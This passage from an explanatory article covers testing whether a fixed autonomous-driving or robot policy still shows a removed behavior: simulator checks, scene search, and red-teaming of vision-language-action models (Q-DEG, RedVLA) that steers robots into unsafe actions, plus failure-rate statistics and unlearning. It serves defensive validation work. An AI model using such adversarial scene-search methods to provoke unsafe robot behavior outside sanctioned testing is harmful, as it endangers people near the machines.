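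Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors point out that repeating a simulation does not correct errors in its model of the world. Running the test in a second simulator can reveal a disagreement, but not which simulator is right. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system failed on the same road in two simulators and passed in a third.

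### Why a correct ranking cannot show absence

Suppose three versions of a driving policy illegally pass school buses in 30%, 10% and 1% of real encounters, and in 3%, 1% and 0% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, so the MMRV is 0, and the correlation between the real and simulated rates is above 0.99. But the third version never passes a bus illegally in simulation, even though it does so in 1% of real encounters.

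The behavior may also depend on a cue that the simulator never produces. In the earlier formula for the failure probability, the simulator replaces p(x) with q(x), its own probability for a course of events x. With v(x) still 1 for a recurrence and 0 otherwise, the simulated rate of recurrence is

Σ q(x) · v(x)

If q(x) is 0 for every x in which the behavior occurs, this rate is 0, even if those events are common on the road. The cue for the behavior might be sunlight on a dirty stop arm, a car pulling up close behind, or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The simulator could still rank policies correctly on ordinary driving, which may not depend on these cues.

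### Testing the simulator with the unfixed version

In a *positive control*, testers run the unfixed version through the same test as the fixed one to check that the test can detect the behavior.

Suppose a maker stages 100 encounters with a real school bus on a closed course and builds a simulated copy of each. The unfixed version illegally drives past the bus in 30 of the real encounters but in only 3 of the copies. The fixed version then completes all 100 copies without illegally passing the bus.

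The simulator can produce what the checking program counts as the target behavior, but only a tenth as often as it occurs in reality. The maker should look at which copies failed. If the real car also failed all 3 of the matching encounters, the simulator is probably reproducing part of the problem. If the real car passed them, the simulated failures may be false alarms, and the control offers little reason to trust the simulator.

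The clean result is weak evidence even about simulated driving. If the fix had changed nothing and 3 of the 200 simulated runs had failed, all three failures would have occurred in the unfixed version by chance about one time in eight.

The maker also cannot assume that the fixed version's real rate is ten times its simulated rate. The factor of ten describes the unfixed version, and a fix can change it. Suppose 3 of the 30 real failures happened because the bus took a long time to load, which the simulator reproduces, and the other 27 because a car pulled up close behind, which it does not. Different fixes would then give these results:

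| Version | Real recurrences in 100 encounters | Simulated recurrences in 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed | 30 | 3 |
| Fixed for long waits only | 27 | 0 |
| Fixed for cars close behind only | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed for both | 0 | 0 |

In simulation, a fix that removes only 3 of the 30 failures looks the same as a complete fix, while one that removes the other 27 appears to do nothing. The maker therefore cannot tell from the clean result in the example whether it has the second or fourth version in the table.

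A recurrence in simulation would be more informative. If the fixed version drove on in one of the copies that had matched a real failure, engineers would have a specific case to examine and a good reason to delay the release. They would still need to check that a simulator error, such as a blurred stop arm, had not caused the recurrence.

The maker's engineers can use the 27 missed failures to improve the simulator. They can compare each real encounter with its simulated copy, find the missing cue and add it, repeating this until the unfixed version fails in about the same encounters in simulation as in reality. They then need to check the improved simulator on new pairs, because it may fit only the first 100 encounters. They should also repeat the control after any major change to the simulator.

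If the unfixed version then failed in about 30 of 100 new copies, and mostly in the right ones, a clean result for the fixed version would be much stronger evidence. But this control would still cover only situations that the unfixed version reaches. If that version always drives off within 12 seconds, it does not test how well the simulator represents the rest of a 40-second wait. To check that part, the maker has to let the fixed version wait at a real bus and compare those encounters with their simulated copies.

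## How do testers search for scenes that bring a behavior back?

Even an accurate simulator covers only the scenes that testers give it. A car that has been corrected to stop passing stopped school buses might still pass one when the sun is low, the bus takes more than a minute to load and another car pulls up close behind. A tester who designs scenes by hand may never combine those three conditions. In *scene search*, a program picks a scene, runs the policy in it, measures how close the policy came to the target behavior and uses that measurement to pick the next scene.

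Suppose a tester describes each school bus scene with six numbers:

- the gap between the car and the bus when the bus's red lights come on
- how long the bus loads
- how close a following car pulls up
- when that car arrives
- how high the sun is
- how much dirt covers the stop arm

The tester also sets realistic limits, such as a loading time between 5 and 120 seconds. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the six numbers would take a million rollouts. At a minute of computing per rollout, one computer would need almost two years. Events during the wait add far more possibilities. If the driver behind can stay put, creep forward or honk in each of 40 seconds, there are 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 12 billion billion.

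Testers can pick scenes at random instead of from a grid, but Corso and colleagues warn that this can become impractical when failures are rare. Their 2020 survey collects better methods from fields such as optimization and robot path planning. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that shares three authors with the survey, brings techniques from several fields into a common framework.

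### A score for near misses

Most searches use a graded score because a yes-or-no verdict gives no guidance until the search has found a failure. For rules written in temporal logic, a natural choice is *robustness*, which is positive if a trajectory follows the rule and negative if it breaks it. A score just above zero means the trajectory nearly broke the rule.

For the school bus, let m be how far the car travels, in meters, past its proper stopping point before anything releases it. If the tester counts more than 1 meter as driving on, the score is

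ρ = 1 − m

A car that stops correctly and stays there scores 1, one that creeps forward 0.9 meters scores 0.1, and one that drives 12 meters scores −11. The score of 0.1 gives testers a reason to try a slightly longer wait or a slightly lower sun, which might bring the behavior back.

This score fails if the car stands perfectly still and then drives off without warning. Every scene that ends before the departure scores 1, so the search is no better than random sampling. If the policy plans a path several seconds ahead, the tester can instead score the longest path it planned while the stop arm was out, because a plan to leave may appear before the car moves. When a score combines several quantities, one measured in thousands can swamp one measured in single digits.

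### Learning from every rollout

*Bayesian optimization* suits slow simulators because it uses all earlier results to choose each new rollout:

1. Run the policy in a few scenes spread across the allowed range and record the scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried scene and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Run the scene that has the lowest plausible score, and add the result to the data.
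4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

One common way to find the lowest plausible score is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction. In an invented example with only the loading time left to choose, the calculation might look like this:

| Loading time | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Prediction minus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
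| 20 seconds | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 45 seconds | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 90 seconds | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The search tries a 90-second wait next. The model predicts a lower score for a 45-second wait, but it has so little data on long waits that a failure at 90 seconds is plausible. The usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, performs poorly with many parameters or rollouts, so this method works best for scenes that a tester can describe with a few numbers.

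### Finding the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* handles events during the rollout. It trains an adversary, a second program that controls things such as the driver behind and the noise in the sensors. At each step the adversary chooses an event x in the current state s and receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of that event's probability. If the rollout ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure gets the highest total reward.

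Suppose that in each of ten seconds the driver behind stays put with probability 0.90, creeps forward with probability 0.09 and honks with probability 0.01. The policy wrongly drives on if the driver honks once or creeps forward three times. A particular sequence with one honk and nine seconds of staying put has probability 0.9⁹ · 0.01, or about 0.0039. One with three creeps and seven seconds of staying put has probability 0.9⁷ · 0.09³, or about 0.00035. The adversary will learn to honk because the sequence with the honk is about 11 times as likely.

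The most likely sequence may not belong to the most common kind of failure. A single honk sequence is more likely than a single creep sequence, but there are only 10 ways to place one honk in ten seconds and 120 ways to place three creeps. Together, the honk sequences have a probability of 3.9% and the creep sequences 4.2%. A maker that fixed only the response to honking would leave more than half of these failures in place.

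Some versions of the method need very little access to the tested system. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system. The adversary could not see the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. An outside tester could run such a search on a company's simulator without seeing the company's software.

### Keeping many different failures

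A search that rewards only failure may return hundreds of versions of the same failure. *Quality-diversity search* sorts scenes into cells by one or more features and tries to find a scene that causes a failure in each cell. For the school bus, each cell might be one combination of loading time and light. Five hundred failures in low sun would fill only the low-sun cells, so a failure at noon would count for more than another in low sun.

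Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, applied this idea to vision-language-action models. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. Each round has four steps:

1. An optimizer proposes eight scenes. A second program repairs any that contradict the instruction, for example by moving a bowl closer to the plate it should be next to.
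2. The policy attempts each scene four times.
3. Q-DEG reads the activity inside the policy's network at the start of each run, a kind of first impression of the scene. It reduces this activity to two numbers, which assign the scene to one of 10,000 cells.
4. The optimizer receives a higher reward for scenes that often cause failure and for scenes in cells with few failures so far. It shifts its next proposals accordingly.

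The researchers tested three policies on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. The policies succeeded in more than 96% of runs in the standard scenes. With 3,200 runs, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which the policies sometimes failed. Often, an optimizer that rewarded only failure found about as many, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements.

If the policy fails all four attempts at a scene, Q-DEG records a failure rate of zero, because it later trains the policy on its own successes and needs scenes that produce some. This rule would be dangerous in a test for recurrence, since a scene in which a car illegally passed the school bus every time would look harmless. A tester should switch the rule off, because the car can always wait at a school bus and so no such scene is too hard for it.

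### Searches that reached real robots

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched over the shapes of objects. Their program moves a few points on a 3D model and bends the rest of the surface to follow. It tries a batch of shapes in simulation, keeps those that cause the most failures, alters them slightly and tries again. For 22 household objects, the final shapes cut a grasping policy's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. Random changes to the same points cut it by 65%, so the policy's weakness explains more of the drop than the search does.

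The researchers then 3D-printed two altered versions of a plug and had a real robot arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded in 22.5% of trials with one altered plug and 55% with the other, down from 90% with the original. These rates were close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. Grasping success also fell from 80% to 30% with an altered bottle and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver, in 20 trials each.

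That study counted any failed grasp or insertion. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for specific unsafe behaviors, which is closer to searching for a behavior that has come back. It records how the gripper moves in an ordinary scene, then places a hazardous or fragile object near the gripper's path. If the unsafe behavior doesn't occur, RedVLA moves the object about a centimeter toward the nearest point where the gripper passed or closed, and runs the scene again. The instruction stays the same, and the robot can still complete its task safely.

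Within ten rounds of adjustment, the six tested policies behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. In three tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials per task, the arms picked up a sharp object or knocked over obstacles in more than 80% of trials.

Policies that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to behave unsafely more often. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the hazard runs, while an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A likely reason is that a robot has to get close to its target before it can touch the hazard beside it. A fix could therefore seem to work only because retraining had made the robot worse at its tasks, so testers should report success on ordinary tasks alongside the unsafe rate.

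For the safety test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the researchers generated pairs of an edited image and an instruction, and a language model discarded the unsuitable ones without using a graded score. Each remaining scene had to contain a hazard that neither the image nor the instruction revealed alone, and some ambiguity, such as two objects that matched the description. The researchers then ran a policy on these scenes in their video simulator. The robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block in one scene, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it in another. Both behaviors occurred again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. These examples show that the method can find real failures, but they give no rate and no measure of how many failures it missed.

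### Are such scenes too strange to matter?

The printed plugs show that the failures are physically possible, but not that a robot is likely to meet such a plug. They therefore only partly answer a possible objection that a search can always find a scene odd enough to defeat any policy.

Testers can make a search prefer likely scenes. If c(x) is the graded score of scene x, p(x) is the scene's probability and λ sets how much likelihood should count, the search can minimize

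c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x)

Suppose a search finds two failures, one that needs a combination of events seen in 1 of every 2,000 encounters with a stopped bus and another that needs a combination seen in 1 of every 100,000. A fleet that encounters 50,000 stopped buses a year would face the first combination about 25 times a year and the second about once every two years. The maker should repair the first failure sooner, but even the second disproves a claim that the behavior can never recur.

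The weak point is p(x), because testers have to estimate it from data or expert judgment, and both are least reliable for rare events. Corso and colleagues mention a method that penalizes scenes in which simulated drivers break traffic laws. That penalty would have steered a search away from the Austin scene, where three human drivers passed the bus illegally, even though it seems like a sensible test of realism.

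Even with good estimates of p(x), a tester can't treat the share of failures in a search as a failure rate, because the search targets scenes likely to cause failures. *Importance sampling* can correct for this with the same kind of weights that off-policy evaluation uses.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violations may prove little, as a yearly competition shows. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that look for rule violations in simulated machines. The programs make ten attempts at each rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

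One rule requires a simulated car to stay below a certain speed for its first 20 seconds. Random search ran all 15,000 simulations without finding a violation. A program based on reinforcement learning found one in every attempt, after an average of 31 simulations. A program that used suggestions from the language model GPT-5 found one on its first simulation in all ten attempts. Breaking the rule apparently takes steady full throttle without braking. Random inputs hardly ever produce that, but a language model can suggest it based on the names "throttle" and "brake".

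A statistical guarantee can also mislead. The program Part-X found no violation of a rule about the gap between two cars in ten attempts, and its upper bound on the share of all possible inputs that would break the rule was zero, with 95% confidence. Two other programs each found violations in eight of their ten attempts. On another rule, Part-X reported the same upper bound even though it had found violations itself. Its bounds depend on a statistical model of the scores between tested points, which can miss a very small region of failures.

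Testers could search until no large gaps remain between tests. Corso and colleagues describe *dispersion*, which measures the largest region without a test in it. But a tester would need a million rollouts, as with the grid, to ensure that every possible combination of the six school bus parameters had a test within 5% of the allowed range on each parameter.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence only about the parameters it varied. None of the six numbers represents a wrong answer from a remote assistant, so a search over them could miss the Austin violation no matter how long it ran.

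Testers can check whether a search is strong enough by running it on the unfixed version as a positive control. Suppose it finds the behavior in 8 of 10 attempts. If the fix had changed nothing, one attempt on the fixed version would miss the behavior 20% of the time, and three attempts would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Three attempts that find nothing would therefore be good evidence that the fix changed something, but they would not rule out a narrower set of failures that the search rarely finds. Each attempt on the fixed version has to start afresh, because rerunning the scenes where the unfixed version failed would miss any failures the fix introduced.

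### Retraining on the scenes that a search finds

Once a search has found failures, testers can train the policy on them. Goel and colleagues did this in simulation, training a separate copy of the policy on each of two altered plugs. On the real arm, one copy succeeded in 90% of trials with its altered plug and the other in 82.5%, and both still handled the original plug well. But the researchers didn't test either copy on the other's altered plug, so the results don't show whether learning one shape helped with the other.

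Zhao and colleagues provide a broader test. They retrained policies on successful runs from Q-DEG's scenes, then tested them on new scenes from three sources: Q-DEG itself, random sampling near the standard scenes, and the search that rewarded only failure. These are the success rates of two of the policies, π0.5 and π0-FAST:

| Test scenes | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | π0-FAST before | π0-FAST after |
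|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes | 98.4% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| Random sampling | 77.4% | 88.1% | 29.2% | 48.7% |
| Failure-only search | 55.0% | 58.0% | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Q-DEG | 38.0% | 81.8% | 54.8% | 56.1% |

Retraining helped π0.5 a lot in new scenes from Q-DEG but hardly at all in new scenes from the failure-only search. For π0-FAST, the gains in both sets were small enough to be due to chance, and its success rate in the standard scenes fell by 7 percentage points. Retraining π0-FAST on scenes from the failure-only search lowered its success rate in Q-DEG's scenes from 54.8% to 36.9% and didn't raise it even in new scenes from that same search.

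The researchers also retrained a policy in simulation for two tasks and ran 20 trials of each task on a real arm. Before retraining, the gripper often went to the same wrong place, such as an empty area beside the bowl. After retraining with Q-DEG, it reached the correct bowl more consistently. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, so the robot didn't have to lift the bowl.

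A safety filter trained on a search's results can have the same uneven coverage. Zhang and colleagues used RedVLA's runs to train a program that detects danger and stops the robot. The program cut the unsafe rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks like those in its training data and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. The ordinary success rate fell by 4 percentage points on the familiar tasks and by 10 on the new ones.

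A maker therefore needs to search again after every round of retraining, and at least one search should use a method that supplied no training scenes. The retrained π0.5 looked largely repaired in Q-DEG's own new scenes, where it failed 18% of the time, but it still failed 42% of the time in scenes from the failure-only search.

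## How many clean trials show that a behavior is rare?

To measure how often a behavior recurs in ordinary use, testers need the mix of encounters found on the road, not the hard cases that a scene search selects. Suppose that after a fix, a car meets 20 stopped school buses and waits correctly at all of them. The observed recurrence rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher.

### From a clean record to an upper limit

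Let r be the probability of a recurrence in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the car gets through n of them cleanly with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A car that illegally passes 5% of buses would still have a clean record after 20 encounters about 36% of the time, so the record hardly counts against a rate of 5%. A car that passes 20% of them would have a clean record only about 1% of the time. Testers usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

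(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean encounters, the limit is 13.9%. When r is small, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. Supporting a claim of less than one recurrence in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 clean encounters, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

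*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a version of this limit that also covers records with failures. If k of n runs failed, the limit is the highest failure rate at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of k or fewer failures.

| Encounters | Upper limit with no recurrence | Upper limit with one recurrence |
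|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

After a single recurrence, the maker would need about 4,740 encounters in total to claim a rate below one in 1,000.

A 95% confidence level means that a car whose true rate is above the claimed limit will pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car that has passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on how likely the fix was to work in the first place.

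### Encounters and miles

If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 500 miles, it must drive about 1.5 million miles to meet 2,995 of them. Google's self-driving fleet drove only about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

That figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that applies the same formula to miles. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would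 need about 400 years to drive that far.

In an exchange on a system safety mailing list, one critic called the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before its mass use, not whether a large fleet has proved safe afterward. The same distinction applies to a patch. A fleet that encounters 50,000 stopped buses a year would collect 2,995 encounters in about 22 days, but if the patched software still failed at 1% of buses, the fleet would illegally pass about 30 of them in that time.

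For a specific behavior, encounters are a better unit than miles. A million miles in July, when most schools are closed, might include hardly any loading buses, so a clean record over that distance would provide almost no evidence about the behavior. The rate per mile also changes when a fleet moves from freeways to suburbs, even if the software stays the same. Testers can also stage encounters on a closed course, where 2,995 of them at five minutes each would take about 250 hours. But counting encounters requires a record of every bus the car met, including those where nothing went wrong, and the public record of Waymo's fix doesn't include that count.

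### What can make the limit wrong

The formula assumes independent trials. Within one wait, each moment depends on the one before, so 400 correct frames from that wait count as one clean trial. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) handles this by scoring each whole rollout as a single result. Separate encounters can also be dependent. Suppose a car completes 3,000 clean encounters at 30 bus stops, 100 at each. If its behavior depends entirely on the layout of the stop, it has passed only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

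Test conditions also have to match real ones. Suppose a car passes buses illegally in 0.11% of real encounters but only 0.06% of simulated ones. It would complete 2,995 simulated encounters cleanly about 17% of the time, so the maker would wrongly claim a rate below 0.1% more than three times as often as the stated 5%. If testers can defend a maximum difference between the real and simulated failure rates, Vincent and colleagues suggest adding it to the upper limit on the failure rate. With a maximum difference of one percentage point, that limit will stay above 1% even after a billion clean simulations.

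The basic formula also doesn't allow for recurrences that nobody notices. If the checking program catches 80% of them at random, the maker needs 3,744 encounters without a detected recurrence to support the claim of one in 1,000. If the program always misses one kind of recurrence, such as passes in which the stop arm is outside the camera's view, no number of encounters will reveal it.

Safety drivers can also hide recurrences. If a driver brakes as the car begins to creep forward, the car has not passed the bus, but it might have if the driver hadn't braked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for software that monitors a car's plans. A safe outcome after an intervention does not show whether the intervention was necessary, so engineers must use the data recorded before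 it to reconstruct what would have happened. The result depends on how they model the car and the other road users. A cautious tester would count a doubtful case as a recurrence.

Salako and Muhammad also find that crude records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In their example, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that lists only "four errors" doesn't distinguish between these, just as a log of "school bus errors" could mix illegal passes with needless stops.

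### Trying again until a version passes

A maker whose first fix fails the test will usually patch it and test again. Suppose ten versions are all bad and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the maker stops at the first pass and reports only that test, the public sees a clean record at 95% confidence.

Vincent and colleagues describe the same effect when a maker keeps the best of several policies, since the winner may only have had the luckiest runs. To keep the overall error at δ across m candidates, each test may have an error of only

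1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

With ten versions and an overall error of 5%, the error allowed for each version is about 0.5%, so each needs about 5,270 clean encounters instead of 2,995.

A maker rarely knows in advance how many patches it will need, so it can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one. The total then never exceeds 5%. The first version needs about 3,690 clean encounters, and each later version needs about 690 more than the one before.

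Restarting the count after a failure has the same effect, even without a patch. A car with a recurrence rate of exactly one in 1,000 will eventually complete 2,995 clean encounters in a row if the tester keeps going.

### Making rare events common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by making dangerous events happen more often in the test than on the road. As before, p(x) is the probability of a course of events x on the road, q(x) is its probability in the test, and v(x) is 1 for a recurrence and 0 otherwise. After n test runs, the estimated rate on the road is

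(1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose the driver behind honks in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The car illegally drives on in 10% of those encounters and never in the others, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need 500,000 encounters to produce about 50 recurrences. If the simulator makes the driver honk in half of all runs, 1,000 runs produce about as many. Each recurrence is weighted by the real honking rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000.

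Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to a real car in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The car drove on real test tracks among simulated vehicles, which were trained to make dangerous maneuvers around it at critical moments. The researchers then weighted the results to recover the rates for ordinary traffic. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

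Such gains depend on knowing which events are dangerous, so importance sampling is much better at measuring a known kind of failure than at showing that no other kind exists. In the honking example, suppose a better fix passes all 1,000 runs, 500 with honking and 500 without. The runs with honking limit the recurrence rate after a honk to 0.6%, which adds at most 0.0006% to the overall rate because honking is so rare. The quiet runs limit the rate in quiet encounters to the same 0.6%. Nearly all real encounters are quiet, so the overall limit is still about 0.6% unless the maker has other evidence that the car is safe when nobody honks.

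Errors in p(x) also carry over to the estimate. If p(x) puts honking at 1 in 1,000 encounters but drivers actually honk in 1 in 100, the estimate is ten times too low.

### Combining real and simulated trials

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues applied it to robots. Let Yᵢ be the result of real trial i, fᵢ the result of its simulated copy, and gⱼ the result of additional simulation j. With n pairs and N additional simulations, the estimate is

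(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ gⱼ

The first term is the average gap between reality and simulation, and the second is the simulated average. Suppose a car illegally passes the bus in 6 of 100 real encounters and in 4 of their simulated copies, so the average gap is 2 percentage points. If the behavior occurs in 500 of 10,000 additional simulations, or 5%, the corrected estimate is 2% + 5% = 7%.

Whether this is better than using the real trials alone depends on whether the simulated and real failures occurred in the same encounters. The 100 real trials alone have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If all 4 simulated failures occurred in encounters that also failed in the real trials, the combined method reduces this to 1.4 points. If none did, the simulations make the estimate worse, raising the standard error to 3.2 points.

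In two experiments with a real robot arm, Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials and found that the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval. In one experiment, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method saved no trials when real and simulated results were uncorrelated. An interval of that width can help judge how well a robot picks up toy vegetables, but it is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

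The method has a more basic problem with rare behaviors. Suppose the behavior recurs in none of 100 real encounters and none of their simulated copies. Every gap is zero, so the estimate equals the simulated rate. If 10,000 additional simulations are also clean, the estimate is zero. But the real encounters are still consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and the extra simulations can't lower that limit, because the pairs contain no evidence that the simulator would reproduce a real recurrence.

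A formula that calculated uncertainty from the spread of the gaps would give an uncertainty of zero. Badithela and colleagues avoid this error by using intervals that remain valid for small samples. Even with their method, a claim of one in 1,000 still requires roughly 3,000 clean real encounters. Pairs from the unfixed version would include failures, but the fix may have changed the gap.

### Counting what engineers already know

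The calculations so far ignore what engineers knew before the test. *Bayesian* methods start with a probability that the car is good enough and update it after each result. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that mileage calculations like Kalra and Paddock's leave out this knowledge, which could help substantially if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

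The starting beliefs are hard to choose. An engineer might reasonably be 90% sure that the recurrence rate is below 1 in 10,000, but few could justify a probability for every possible rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst case consistent with them for the rest.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most r, a higher number. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good car has a rate of exactly ε, while a bad one is only just above r, where it is hardest to catch. After n clean encounters, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

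θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and r is 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence before testing | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs far fewer encounters, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. Strigini warns that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it. He and Bev Littlewood similarly argued in 1993 that the limited flying before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to assessors' existing confidence in a claim of one accident per billion flight hours.

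### Whether a patch resets the count

Suppose the fixed car completes 3,000 clean encounters, and its maker then updates the software that predicts other road users' movements. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that, under standard methods, those encounters would have to be discarded because the methods assume a constant failure rate. Waymo's school bus fault supports this caution, since it appeared only after an update to the prediction software.

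But starting over after every update may make a strong claim impossible. If a fleet needs 22 days to collect enough encounters and receives new software every two weeks, it will never finish. Starting over also means testing a car with a small correction as if it were a completely new car.

Even if the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, it can be too optimistic to start with the same beliefs about its failure rate. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves this. The change may have turned a bad system into a mediocre one, which still fails but is much more likely to pass the test. In one of the paper's examples, the old version has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the new one passes 10,000 tests. Starting from the old beliefs gives an expected failure rate of about 8 in 100,000 for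 the new version, but if all we know is that it is no worse, the expected rate could be as high as about 14 in 100,000.

In another example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old version's rate is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected rate for the new version is 11%. Ten clean tests reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. More clean tests never bring it below 0.1%, because the old evidence does not support a lower figure. The old record therefore helps a maker quickly regain its earlier confidence but not exceed it.

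Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found that under some assumptions, more clean experience with the old version can reduce confidence in the new one, because the better the old version looks, the more likely the new one is to be worse. To avoid this, they require *unconditional improvement*, meaning the assessor has the same confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true rate. The formula above, with φ in place of θ, then gives the worst-case confidence in the new version, even with unlimited clean experience of the old one. If the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the maker still needs 830 new clean encounters for 95% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000.

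Whether clean trials from before a patch still count depends more on the kind of patch than on its size. If a maker adds an independent monitor that can only keep the car stopped beside a loading bus, the new version should pass illegally only where the old version would have. This is close to the example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use to justify unconditional improvement. Retraining a neural network, however, can change the car's behavior anywhere, just as retraining on Q-DEG's scenes made robot policies worse at the standard ones. A maker can therefore reasonably argue for keeping the earlier evidence after adding such a monitor, but should start a new count after retraining.

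Evidence from before the original school bus fix is even less useful for this claim, because the unfixed version illegally passed buses. That evidence can support a claim that the car still handles red lights or pedestrians well, if the fix didn't affect that behavior.

A company can also limit the risk while it collects new evidence. In Salako and Muhammad's *confidence bootstrapping*, the company releases a car in stages. At each stage, it calculates a conservative probability that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited time. As the fleet operates safely for longer, the prediction becomes stronger and the company can add more cars. For a school bus patch, the company could run the new software on 20 cars before installing it on 2,000, so that far fewer children are exposed before someone notices a failed patch.

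## How have robot models been tested after unlearning?

Unlearning a behavior in a vision-language-action model means changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) presents one way to do this. In one of its examples, a robot arm told to "Pick blue cup" grasps the red cup instead.

### How VLA-Forget edits a model

The main experiments use OpenVLA, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the camera image into numbers, and a connector converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with the instruction and outputs the arm's next movement. An unwanted behavior can depend on all three parts, so if engineers edit only the vision encoder, the language model may still produce the old movement.

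Engineers first sort recorded examples into three sets:

- The *forget set* contains the behavior to remove.
- The *retain set* contains behavior to keep.
- The *boundary set* contains scenes and instructions that closely resemble those in the forget set but in which the robot should act as before.

Training then minimizes

L_retain + a · L_feature − b · L_forget − c · L_mismatch

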